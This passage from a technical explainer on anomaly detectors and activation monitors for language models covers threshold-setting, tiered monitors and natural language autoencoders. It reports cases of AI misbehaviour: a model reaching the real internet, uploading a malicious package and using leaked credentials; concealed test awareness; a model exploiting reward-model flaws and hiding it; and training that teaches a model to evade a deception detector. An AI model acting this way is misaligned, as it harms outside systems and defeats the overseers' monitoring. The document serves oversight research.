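4. **Separate agreement from disagreement.** Report the AUROC separately for runs in which both mechanisms give the same answer. If the detector works only where the answers differ, it may be reacting to wrong answers. Johnston and colleagues' detectors passed this check. On Llama, for example, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.750 where Alice and Bob agreed and 0.712 where they disagreed.
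5. **Confirm which mechanism was active.** A reader of Jenner's post suggested a string of gibberish that makes a model answer 170 to any sum, and using it with 78 + 92, where 170 is correct. The reply noted that one can't then be sure the string is responsible. Changing the sum to 78 + 93 would help. If the model still answers 170, the string is probably in control.
6. **Remove the mechanism but keep the prompts.** Repeat the test on a copy of the model without the planted behavior. The AUROC should fall to about 0.5.
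7. **Test unfamiliar anomalies and several models.** Report each result as well as the average. Llama's average of 0.741 combined near-perfect results on arithmetic with failures elsewhere, and describes neither.

The test also needs enough runs. With 50 normal and 50 anomalous runs, a detector that guesses at random will reach an AUROC of 0.6 or more about 4% of the time. A developer who tries 20 combinations of layer and score on so few runs should expect about one to reach 0.6 by chance.

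## Setting the threshold and keeping the detector in use

Suppose we apply a detector that has passed its tests to a million runs, ten of them abnormal. It catches 90% of abnormal runs and has a false-positive rate of 1%, so it raises 9 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Someone investigating the alarms would have to check about 1,100 runs for each abnormal one they find.

A good AUROC doesn't rule this out, because it averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody could use. If a detector scores 1% of normal runs above every anomaly and the rest below every anomaly, its AUROC is 0.99, but it catches no anomalies at any threshold with a false-positive rate below 1%.

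*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of this. The team trained a probe to detect when someone is using a model for hacking. On a test with 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless requests, the probe had a slightly higher AUROC (0.962) than three language models that judged the requests by reading them (0.948–0.957). At false-positive rates below 10%, however, all three language models did better. With strict thresholds, the probe caught 67.6% of the harmful requests and flagged 2% of the harmless ones. Kimi K3, one of the language models, caught 57.6% and flagged one harmless request (0.13%). At these rates, a million runs with ten anomalies would give about 7 true and 20,000 false alarms with the probe, and about 6 true and 1,300 false alarms with Kimi.

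### A second check

One way to reduce false alarms is to run a second detector on everything the first one flags. If it has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first one's, it keeps about 8 of the 9 true alarms and 100 of the 10,000 false ones. About one alarm in 13 is then real, but the combined system misses two anomalies instead of one.

Independence here means that the second detector is no more likely to flag a normal run that the first one flagged than any other normal run. This often won't be true. Suppose that 5,000 of the million runs are harmless conversations in Swahili, a language missing from both detectors' training data, and that both detectors flag all of them. Each detector also flags 5,000 other normal runs at random. Requiring both detectors to flag a run cuts the random false alarms to about 25 but keeps all 5,000 Swahili conversations. Each detector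 still has a false-positive rate of 1%, but together they produce about 50 times as many false alarms as independence would predict.

Shared errors on the anomalies do less harm. If the second detector misses only the run that the first one missed, all 9 true alarms remain.

A developer can check for shared false alarms before launch by running both detectors on 100,000 fresh trusted runs. The first detector should flag about 1,000. If the second flags about 10 of those, the false alarms are close to independent. If it flags several hundred, both detectors are reacting to the same harmless differences. Keenan and colleagues expect functional attribution to make different mistakes from detectors based on activations, but they leave measuring the difference to future work.

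### Setting the threshold from trusted runs

To set a threshold, the developer scores trusted runs that she didn't use to fit the detector. For a false-positive rate of 0.1%, she chooses a threshold that one in 1,000 of those scores exceeds.

With only 1,000 held-out runs, this threshold depends on one or two extreme scores. If she uses the highest score, the true false-positive rate will be 0.1% on average, but about one time in 20 it will be above 0.3%. If n is the number of held-out runs and p is the false-positive rate, the typical relative error in estimating p is about 1/√(np):

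| Held-out runs | Expected false alarms at 0.1% | Typical error in the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 32% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 10% |

Showing only that the false-alarm rate is below some limit takes fewer runs. About 3,000 runs without a false alarm are enough for 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. One of the language models flagged none of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. Alfano and colleagues used a slightly more cautious formula and put the upper limit on the model's false-alarm rate at 0.12%.

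These figures apply only if the runs are independent. A thousand runs from one user, or a thousand variations on one question, provide much less information than a thousand independent runs.

The developer also has to decide whether to count false alarms per step or per session. If an AI agent takes 100 steps in a session and each step has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the detector will interrupt 9.5% of harmless sessions. Alfano and colleagues therefore set their thresholds by the share of sessions flagged, since one false alarm can interrupt a user's work.

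The target false-positive rate often depends on how many alarms people can investigate. If they can investigate 100 a day and the network does a million runs a day, the rate has to be about 0.01%, and estimating it to within 10% takes a million held-out runs. Nobody will verify the mechanism behind that many runs, but ordinary unverified traffic may be good enough for this step if anomalies are very rare. With ten anomalies in a million runs, at most ten of the top 100 scores belong to anomalies, so the threshold will be only slightly too high.

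Developers who have examples of what they want to catch can weigh false alarms against misses when they set the threshold. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) did this at Google DeepMind for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose the threshold that minimized a weighted average of the two error rates, with a weight of 50 on flagging ordinary prompts and 5 on missing attacks. Flagging one more ordinary prompt in every 1,000 therefore counted the same as missing one more attack in every 100. An anomaly detector's developer usually has only planted examples for estimating how often the detector misses anomalies.

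### Fixed and moving thresholds

A threshold guarantees a false-positive rate only on runs like the held-out runs used to set it. Alfano and colleagues chose thresholds that flagged at most 1% of harmless validation sessions. The same thresholds then flagged 0.09% of harmless coding sessions and 2% of harmless cybersecurity requests, a rate more than 20 times higher.

Keenan and colleagues suggest either fixing the threshold using the trusted runs or letting it move with the scores of recent runs. A fixed threshold makes more sense when the traffic is stable and the trusted runs represent it well. It also makes the number of alarms informative. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a detector that checks 100,000 runs a day should raise about 100 false alarms, with a typical daily variation of about 10, so 200 alarms in a day would mean that something has changed.

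A moving threshold, such as one that always flags the top 0.1% of the last 100,000 runs, keeps the workload steady while the traffic changes. This can help in the first weeks of a new product, before the developer has a representative set of trusted runs. But it can hide anomalies. If 1% of runs become anomalous and all of them score higher than any normal run, a detector that flags the top 0.1% catches only a tenth of them. It also raises just as many alarms in a week with no anomalies.

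It is probably safer to keep a fixed threshold for alarms and use recent scores to watch for drift. When the scores rise, the developer can inspect a sample of the new runs and add the harmless ones to the trusted set before moving the threshold.

### A cheap detector first

Keenan and colleagues propose using detectors in tiers. A fast activation detector with a low threshold checks every run, and a slower method, such as their functional attribution, checks the runs it flags. Functional attribution takes about 12 seconds per run on Gemma 2-2B, so checking a million runs would take 139 days of processor time. If a first detector with a 1% false-positive rate passed on 10,000 of those runs, checking them would take 33 hours.

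The first threshold should be low because the second detector can remove false alarms but can't recover anomalies that never reach it. Suppose that lowering the threshold raises the first detector's detection rate from 90% to 99% and its false-positive rate from 1% to 5%. If the two detectors' errors are independent, together they catch 8.9 of the ten anomalies instead of 8.1, and leave 500 false alarms instead of 100. The second detector also has five times as many runs to check. Whether the extra detections justify the extra false alarms and checking depends on how much harm a missed anomaly could do.

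A low threshold doesn't help if the first detector has almost no signal. The Mahalanobis distance barely beat chance on the software engineer's biography, so a first tier built on it would pass on little more than a random sample of the hostile runs. Most of them would never reach functional attribution, which could have detected them. Sending some unflagged runs to the second tier at random helps find common failures of this kind but does little for rare ones, since a 1% sample has about a 10% chance of including any of ten anomalies.

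Kramár and colleagues combine a probe trained on labeled examples with a language model. They use the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high, and send the uncertain cases in between to the language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars are wide. A version that cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt also did better than Flash alone.

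McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, also combined probes with language models, in their case to find conversations that might lead to significant harm. For the conversations where the probe was least certain, they averaged its judgment with the language model's. In a post with the same title, they report that averaging helped even when the language model alone performed worse than the probe, which suggests that the two made different mistakes.

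An anomaly detector's highest scores can't be handled the way this scheme handles them. A high score from a probe for cyberattacks is direct evidence of an attack, but a high anomaly score is evidence only that the run differs from normal, so even the highest scores need a second check.

### What can invalidate a detector after launch

**Model updates.** A detector that stores activations works only with the weights that produced them. If retraining swapped the two neurons in the toy airplane classifier, every output would stay the same, but an ordinary airplane would produce the activations (0, 1), which the checkerboard used to produce. The old detector would flag every ordinary airplane and accept the checkerboard.

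After any update, the developer should therefore run the trusted inputs through the new model, refit the detector, set a new threshold and repeat the tests. She should also check again that the runs can be trusted, because the new model may have learned to answer a pharmacy question by detecting the double space, even if the old one used its knowledge of drug interactions.

People will start using the network with languages, topics and tools that the trusted set doesn't include. Monitors trained on labeled examples have this problem too. Alfano and colleagues found that their probe did worse on real deployment data than on their synthetic data at the same thresholds, and they don't yet know how well it would transfer to other deployed systems.

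**Longer inputs.** Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, most of it computer code. The probes differ in how they combine the scores of individual tokens:

| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
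| Highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Highest average over ten neighboring tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

All four methods look usable on short prompts, but the first two fail on long ones. Averaging misses attacks because the ordinary tokens outweigh the attack tokens. If 100 tokens of an attack score +10 each and ordinary tokens score −1, the average is 4.5 in a prompt of 200 tokens but almost exactly −1 in a prompt of a million. Taking the highest score avoids this but raises more false alarms as prompts get longer. If one ordinary token in a million gets a very high score by accident, a prompt of 100 tokens has a 0.01% chance of containing such a token, and a prompt of a million tokens has a 63% chance.

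The method in the third row, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments, needs several neighboring tokens to score high together. Training an attention-based probe directly on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. An anomaly detector that combines scores across tokens can make the same two errors, so its developer should measure the false-positive rate separately for short and long runs.

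Penalizing high anomaly scores during training, or keeping whichever version of a model sets off the fewest alarms, can lower the scores without removing the behavior behind them, which makes the detector less informative. A summary in FAR.AI's *All Publications* reports that training against a deception detector could teach a model to evade it, but that a strong enough penalty for drifting from the original model prevented this. It would still be sensible to keep a second detector that is not used for training or for choosing between models.

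More generally, Keenan and colleagues warn that determined adversaries can evade detectors based on activations.

### What laboratories use

Several AI companies have described monitors that read activations, and some have published costs and error rates.

| Monitor | Published cost | Published error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's selected probe | Less than 1/10,000 of the cost of a language model classifier | Missed 8.6% of short attacks and flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts in tests |
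| Anthropic's classifiers | 1/40 of the cost of an earlier version | Refused 0.05% of live traffic |
| Reflection AI's probe | 0.6–4.8% less output with 64 simultaneous users | Missed 6.9% of harmful passages and flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions in tests |

These error rates aren't comparable, because each company used different data and counted different things. Only Anthropic's figure comes from live traffic.

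Google DeepMind uses probes against cyberattacks in public versions of Gemini. Research by Kramár and colleagues informed those probes, but the error rates in the table are for the research versions. At these rates, a million ordinary short prompts would produce about 7,000 false alarms, which is one reason to have a language model recheck some of the probe's decisions.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes an Anthropic system that screens all conversations with lightweight classifiers and passes only suspicious ones to classifiers that need more computation. It combines probes on the model's activations with separate classifiers that don't use them. The system refuses 0.05% of requests, or 500 per million. That is an upper limit on the share of harmless requests it refuses, since some of the refusals were presumably correct. In an earlier Anthropic project, *Cost-Effective Constitutional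 Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that simple probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model and added almost no computation, which makes probes appealing as a first stage.

Reflection AI's probe has about 350,000 parameters and reads the activations of the company's Beam model at every token. Alfano and colleagues trained it on more than a million labeled passages and measured both the arithmetic it requires and its effect on serving speed. When the probe shared a graphics processor with Beam, users waited a median of 385 milliseconds for the first token instead of 288, because the system held back each token until the probe had scored it. Giving the probe its own processor reduced the loss of output from 4.8% to 0.6%, but required five processors instead of four.

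They also replayed recorded attacks that had succeeded against Beam, counting an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the model's response. Monitoring reduced the attack success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. It also reduced the number of harmful behaviors with at least one successful attack from 77 to 16, out of 88 kinds tested.

OpenAI uses activation probes to monitor its own models when they are used inside the company. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the probes as layer 0 of a system meant to detect misaligned or unauthorized behavior by AI agents. The layers above are a model that reviews the agents' behavior, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. Keenan and colleagues propose the same tiered approach with fewer tiers.

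Many monitors don't use activations. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, report that it is now common to have a language model review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. They also report that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that people don't yet understand well how effective they are or where they fail.

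The three monitors in the table learned from labeled examples of what they should catch, so none is a mechanistic anomaly detector. No laboratory appears to have published an error rate for a mechanistic anomaly detector on live traffic.

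## Investigating an alarm

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to check prescriptions, and a detector flags a run in which the model answered "safe" for a pair of drugs. A pharmacist confirms that the answer is correct, so it doesn't help identify what was unusual about the run. The prescription visibly differs from the trusted ones in that it uses Portuguese brand names and has a clinic code, K-17, in its header. Either difference could have set off the alarm, but so could something not visible in the text.

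### From a score to a hypothesis

A fault in the data is the easiest explanation to check. The investigator repeats the run with the same weights, text formatting and layer numbering she used for the trusted set. A cut-off file, a missing marker at the start of the user's turn or an unannounced model update can each shift the activations enough to cause an alarm. If the alarm disappears once she corrects the fault, she can stop investigating.

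Otherwise she looks for similar runs. If 40 flagged runs all carry the code K-17, the code becomes the main suspected cause. She also needs the unflagged runs, because if 200 prescriptions with Portuguese names scored normally, the names alone can't explain the alarm.

This search has to be wide. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one incident. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that contained them. The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

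The next step is to find which layers drove the score. A squared Mahalanobis distance splits into one term per layer:

D² = Σᵢ dᵢ (Pd)ᵢ

Here d lists each layer's deviation from its trusted average, and P is the inverse covariance matrix. Suppose the hospital's detector combines four layers that vary independently on trusted runs, and they deviate by 0.5, 1, 6 and 2 standard deviations. Then D² is 0.25 + 1 + 36 + 4 = 41.25, so D is 6.4, and the third layer supplies 87% of D². If the layers are correlated, each layer's term also depends on the other layers' deviations and can be negative, so the split is only a guide to where to look. The same formula can rank the neurons within a layer. A large term shows only that a component was unusual. To find out whether the answer depended on that component, she has to replace its activation and check whether the answer changes.

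A useful hypothesis predicts something that its rivals don't. When Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company during a security exercise, it might have thought the company was fictional, or it might have thought it had permission. Anthropic replayed the run with different evidence added:

| Evidence added | Replays in which the model acted on the company's site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing a years-old business | 67% |
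| A banner forbidding access | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Signs that the company was real made almost no difference, while signs that the attack was forbidden made a large one. The model's mistaken belief that it had permission therefore explains the attack better.

In the hospital example, the first hypotheses come from the two visible differences. If there are no clues in the text, an investigator can examine the active features of a sparse autoencoder, draw an attribution graph, or use a newer method that describes activations in plain English.

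### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs) at Anthropic in May 2026. An NLA consists of two language models, both made from the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives an activation h, which is the residual stream at one token and one layer, in the place where a word's embedding would normally go. It writes a description z of a few short paragraphs.
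2. The reconstructor reads only z and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation.

The training objective is to minimize the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the original activation from its description. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that lead to a small error.

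The objective doesn't require readable English, and when the researchers began with plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. They therefore first fine-tuned both parts on descriptions by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read passages of text and guessed what a model would be attending to at the end of each. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbalizer close to the style of those descriptions.

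The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. In the toy airplane classifier, an ordinary airplane gives (1, 0) and the checkerboard gives (0, 1), so the average of the two is (0.5, 0.5) and each lies at a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), the squared error is 0.08 and the FVE is 0.84. The Claude NLAs began at about 0.3–0.4 and finished at 0.6–0.8.

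Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks where they knew what information the activations should contain. Scores rose during training, but sometimes only slightly, as when the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83% to 86% on a classification task. The descriptions therefore became more informative, but people may not need an NLA to get this information, since a language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks.

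The researchers also checked whether the two parts had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the FVE only a little, so the reconstructor wasn't relying on exact wording.

### False descriptions

NLA descriptions contain many errors, such as invented quotations or the name of a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a passage's theme were correct, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. A claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighboring tokens. Deleting a true claim usually worsens the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect is too noisy to verify individual claims. All these checks concern claims about the text, and rereading the prompt can't verify a claim about what the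 model believes.

A description can be false even when it allows a good reconstruction. Suppose a verbalizer writes "horse" for every ordinary airplane and "boat" for every checkerboard, and the reconstructor learns to turn "horse" into (1, 0) and "boat" into (0, 1). The FVE is 1, although both descriptions are false. Translating them into French might not expose the error, because a reconstructor that can process French would turn "cheval" into (1, 0) too. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) distinguishes between identifying an activation, which this test measures, and describing it correctly.

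An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B had a similar result. The experimenters started with descriptions that Claude had deliberately filled with falsehoods, then trained the NLA as usual. Its FVE reached 0.68, close to the 0.70 of a normally trained NLA, but over 99% of its claims about the text were wrong. The normal NLA also did poorly, with the share of its claims that held up falling from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. These were small NLAs with little training data, and the Opus 4.6 figures are much better, but the experiment shows that FVE doesn't distinguish the two kinds of NLA. Even so, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that the reconstruction score is the main criterion NLA users apply.

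Another reason for caution is that an NLA can omit the deviation that set off the alarm and still score well. Suppose an activation has a standard deviation of 0.1 on trusted runs and deviates by 0.4 on the flagged run. This deviation adds 16 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, but omitting it adds at most 0.16 to the reconstruction error.

Changes to training can reduce these errors. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a judge model to reward true claims and penalize false ones near the end of training, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate. Doing this throughout training made them vague. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained the verbalizer on how well its text fits a range of possible activations, which limited the growth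 of false claims on three families of open models.

Bazzani and Mossing also found that longer training can make an NLA less useful to an auditor. Scores fell after the first 100 steps on two of their tests, identifying when a book was written and naming a technique behind a math answer, while reconstruction kept improving. Neither longer training nor their improvements helped on another test, which was to determine whether a misleading mark next to a wrong option had caused the model's error. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. An investigator who wants to know whether K-17 changed the answer should therefore remove K-17 and rerun the model.

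Investigators can also test an NLA's description by intervening on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description at the line break suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and about half of the attempts produced the intended new rhyme. This is good evidence that the NLA had found something the answer depended on, but it doesn't show that every sentence of the description was right.

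### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or other languages. The NLA descriptions mentioned the language of the reply long before the model used it. In one case they mentioned Russian before the word "vodka", the only plausible cue in the prompt, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The researchers suspected faulty training examples and found some in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. These examples are independent evidence, so the finding holds even if the descriptions were inaccurate.

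In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and reused that result, and an attribution graph supported this. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone.

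The audit also looked for cases where the model was aware of being tested but didn't say so. In one test, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It declined and never wrote that the situation might be a test, but the NLA's description included the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To measure how common this was, the researchers had an NLA describe 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if a grader model found it in any of the descriptions.

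By this measure, the rate of test awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never expressed it in writing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives rates of 16% on a test of destructive coding, 26% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% in ordinary use of Claude.ai. Steering the model's activations toward or away from test awareness moved the measure in the expected direction. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged, though several differences were within noise.

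The percentages don't measure how strongly the model suspected a test. If the grader wrongly found awareness in one description in 1,000, and its errors were independent, the rule would count 4.9% of transcripts by mistake. Reading more tokens would raise that rate. On the blackmail test, the measure found awareness less often than the model expressed it in writing. Šekrst and Geld add that an internal state representing artificial-looking prompts would respond to all these changes just as a belief about being tested would. The comparisons show that the model's activations differ between tests and ordinary use, but they don't establish what that difference represents.

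A separate benchmark tested whether NLAs help someone find a hidden cause. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the reward model, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. The reward model is the system that scores answers during training. An AI auditor succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting the flaws. Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA succeeded 12–15% of the time, and auditors with other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time. When auditors could search only the early training text, which contained a fictional paper describing the flaws, plain search worked well and the NLA added nothing. The choice of layer also mattered. An NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual quirks but not the motive behind them.

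### What the incident assessment found inside the models

In the most serious of the 2026 incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to attack a fictional company on a closed network, but a configuration error let it reach the real internet. It uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials that one of these systems leaked to enter a real security company's database. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that all this was a simulation.

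When Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30, it thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. For the September assessment, Anthropic examined whether the models had really believed this. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the run one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said the systems were real in about 1% of its actions.

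The investigators also replayed the moment when the model committed to the upload. When they added signs of a real network, the model said the target might be real more often, rising from about 11% to 88% of replays, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. When they added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never used that upload route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

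They then looked for doubts that the model hadn't expressed, using NLAs and a tool called the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually precede a given word:

| What the investigators examined | What they found |
|---|---|
| 234 actions in which Mythos 5 called the environment simulated | NLA descriptions suggested it was real in 44 (19%) |
| Sentences with the same claim | The template lens showed words of doubt, such as "perhaps", at 11.6% of tokens, compared with 8.2% in similar text |
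| 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless | NLA descriptions consistently suggested rationalization in 103 (4%) |
| 210 answers in which another model said it would not attack real targets but continued anyway | The same signal appeared in 10 (5%), and not reliably in answers where that model stopped |

None of this settles what Mythos 5 believed. Anthropic notes that "building a justification for continuing" may simply describe what the model was writing, since it was arguing that it could continue. The word "real" is also ambiguous. In one description, the model had confirmed that "a real Stripe Checkout page loaded", which could mean only that the page worked. Applying the same NLA to runs that were actually simulated would show how often it produces such phrases there too.

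Anthropic considered the internal evidence inconclusive by itself, and only weak evidence that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. It trusted the model's written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more. It concluded, mainly from the model's behavior, that the model had interpreted evidence in a biased way and pursued its task recklessly. Anthropic found no single root cause, but it thinks that leaving some alignment exercises out of Mythos 5's training was a mistake that probably contributed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate independently.

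The model's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when it saw the actions without the reasoning. An investigator is better off examining what a model did before reading its explanation.

### Three verdicts on one prescription

The hospital's investigator has ruled out a data fault and traced most of the score to the third layer. She edits the prescription, then replaces the model's third-layer activations with those from a similar trusted run. The invented results below would support three different verdicts. The alarm threshold is 4, and the lead is how much more strongly the model favors "safe" than "unsafe".

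| Test | Harmless novelty | Harmful mechanism | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use generic drug names | Score falls from 6.4 to 2.1 | Score stays at 6.3 | Score stays at 6.2 |
| Remove K-17 | Score stays at 6.3 | Score falls to 2.0 | Score stays at 6.1 |
| Substitute a dangerous pair of drugs | "Unsafe" | "Safe", but "unsafe" without K-17 | "Unsafe" |
| Replace the third-layer activations | Lead stays near 3.0 | Lead falls from 3.0 to 0.4 | Lead falls from 3.0 to 1.1 |

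**Harmless novelty.** The brand names raised the score, but the model still recognizes a dangerous pair, and the unusual activations hardly affect its answer. She can release the answer and add varied, verified prescriptions with Portuguese names to the trusted set. She should then refit the detector and check that it still catches planted anomalies in such prescriptions, because the new examples could have made it too permissive.

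**Harmful mechanism.** The code makes the model approve a dangerous drug pair, so the original answer was right only by luck. The hospital should stop relying on the model's approvals and have pharmacists recheck every past prescription that contains the code, including those the detector never flagged. The developer can look for the cause in the training data, build a probe for the mechanism, and repeat the tests after retraining. This verdict doesn't require proof of sabotage, since the model may have learned the shortcut because all the K-17 prescriptions in its training data happened to be safe.

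The alarm remains unexplained. Neither visible difference accounts for the score, and the model passes the one dangerous pair she tried. Yet replacing the third-layer activations removes most of the lead, so something unusual probably contributed to the answer. The replacement may itself have disturbed the model, so she should repeat it with activations from several trusted runs. Until she knows more, a pharmacist should decide similar cases. She should keep the run out of the trusted set, save its input, activations and model version, and search for others like it. If she finds more, or if errors could seriously harm patients, the hospital should restrict the model's use without waiting for an explanation.

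*If we had a misalignment warning shot* observes that researchers who investigate worrying behavior have mostly found benign explanations. That is a reason to investigate before accusing a model of bad intent, but the unexplained cases may still be harmful. Suppose 10 of 1,000 alarms come from harmful mechanisms. Investigators find harmless explanations for 940 of the other 990 and identify six of the harmful ones. Of the 54 alarms left, four are harmful, or about 7%, compared with 1% at the start. An alarm that remains unexplained after investigation is therefore more likely to be harmful than a new one, provided that investigators don't explain away harmful runs as readily as harmless ones.

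According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, ideally with independent researchers conducting or reviewing the work. If an alarm remains unexplained, the log lets investigators return to the run when they have better tools or a second example. Anthropic could revise its July account within six weeks because it still had the transcripts and could replay them.
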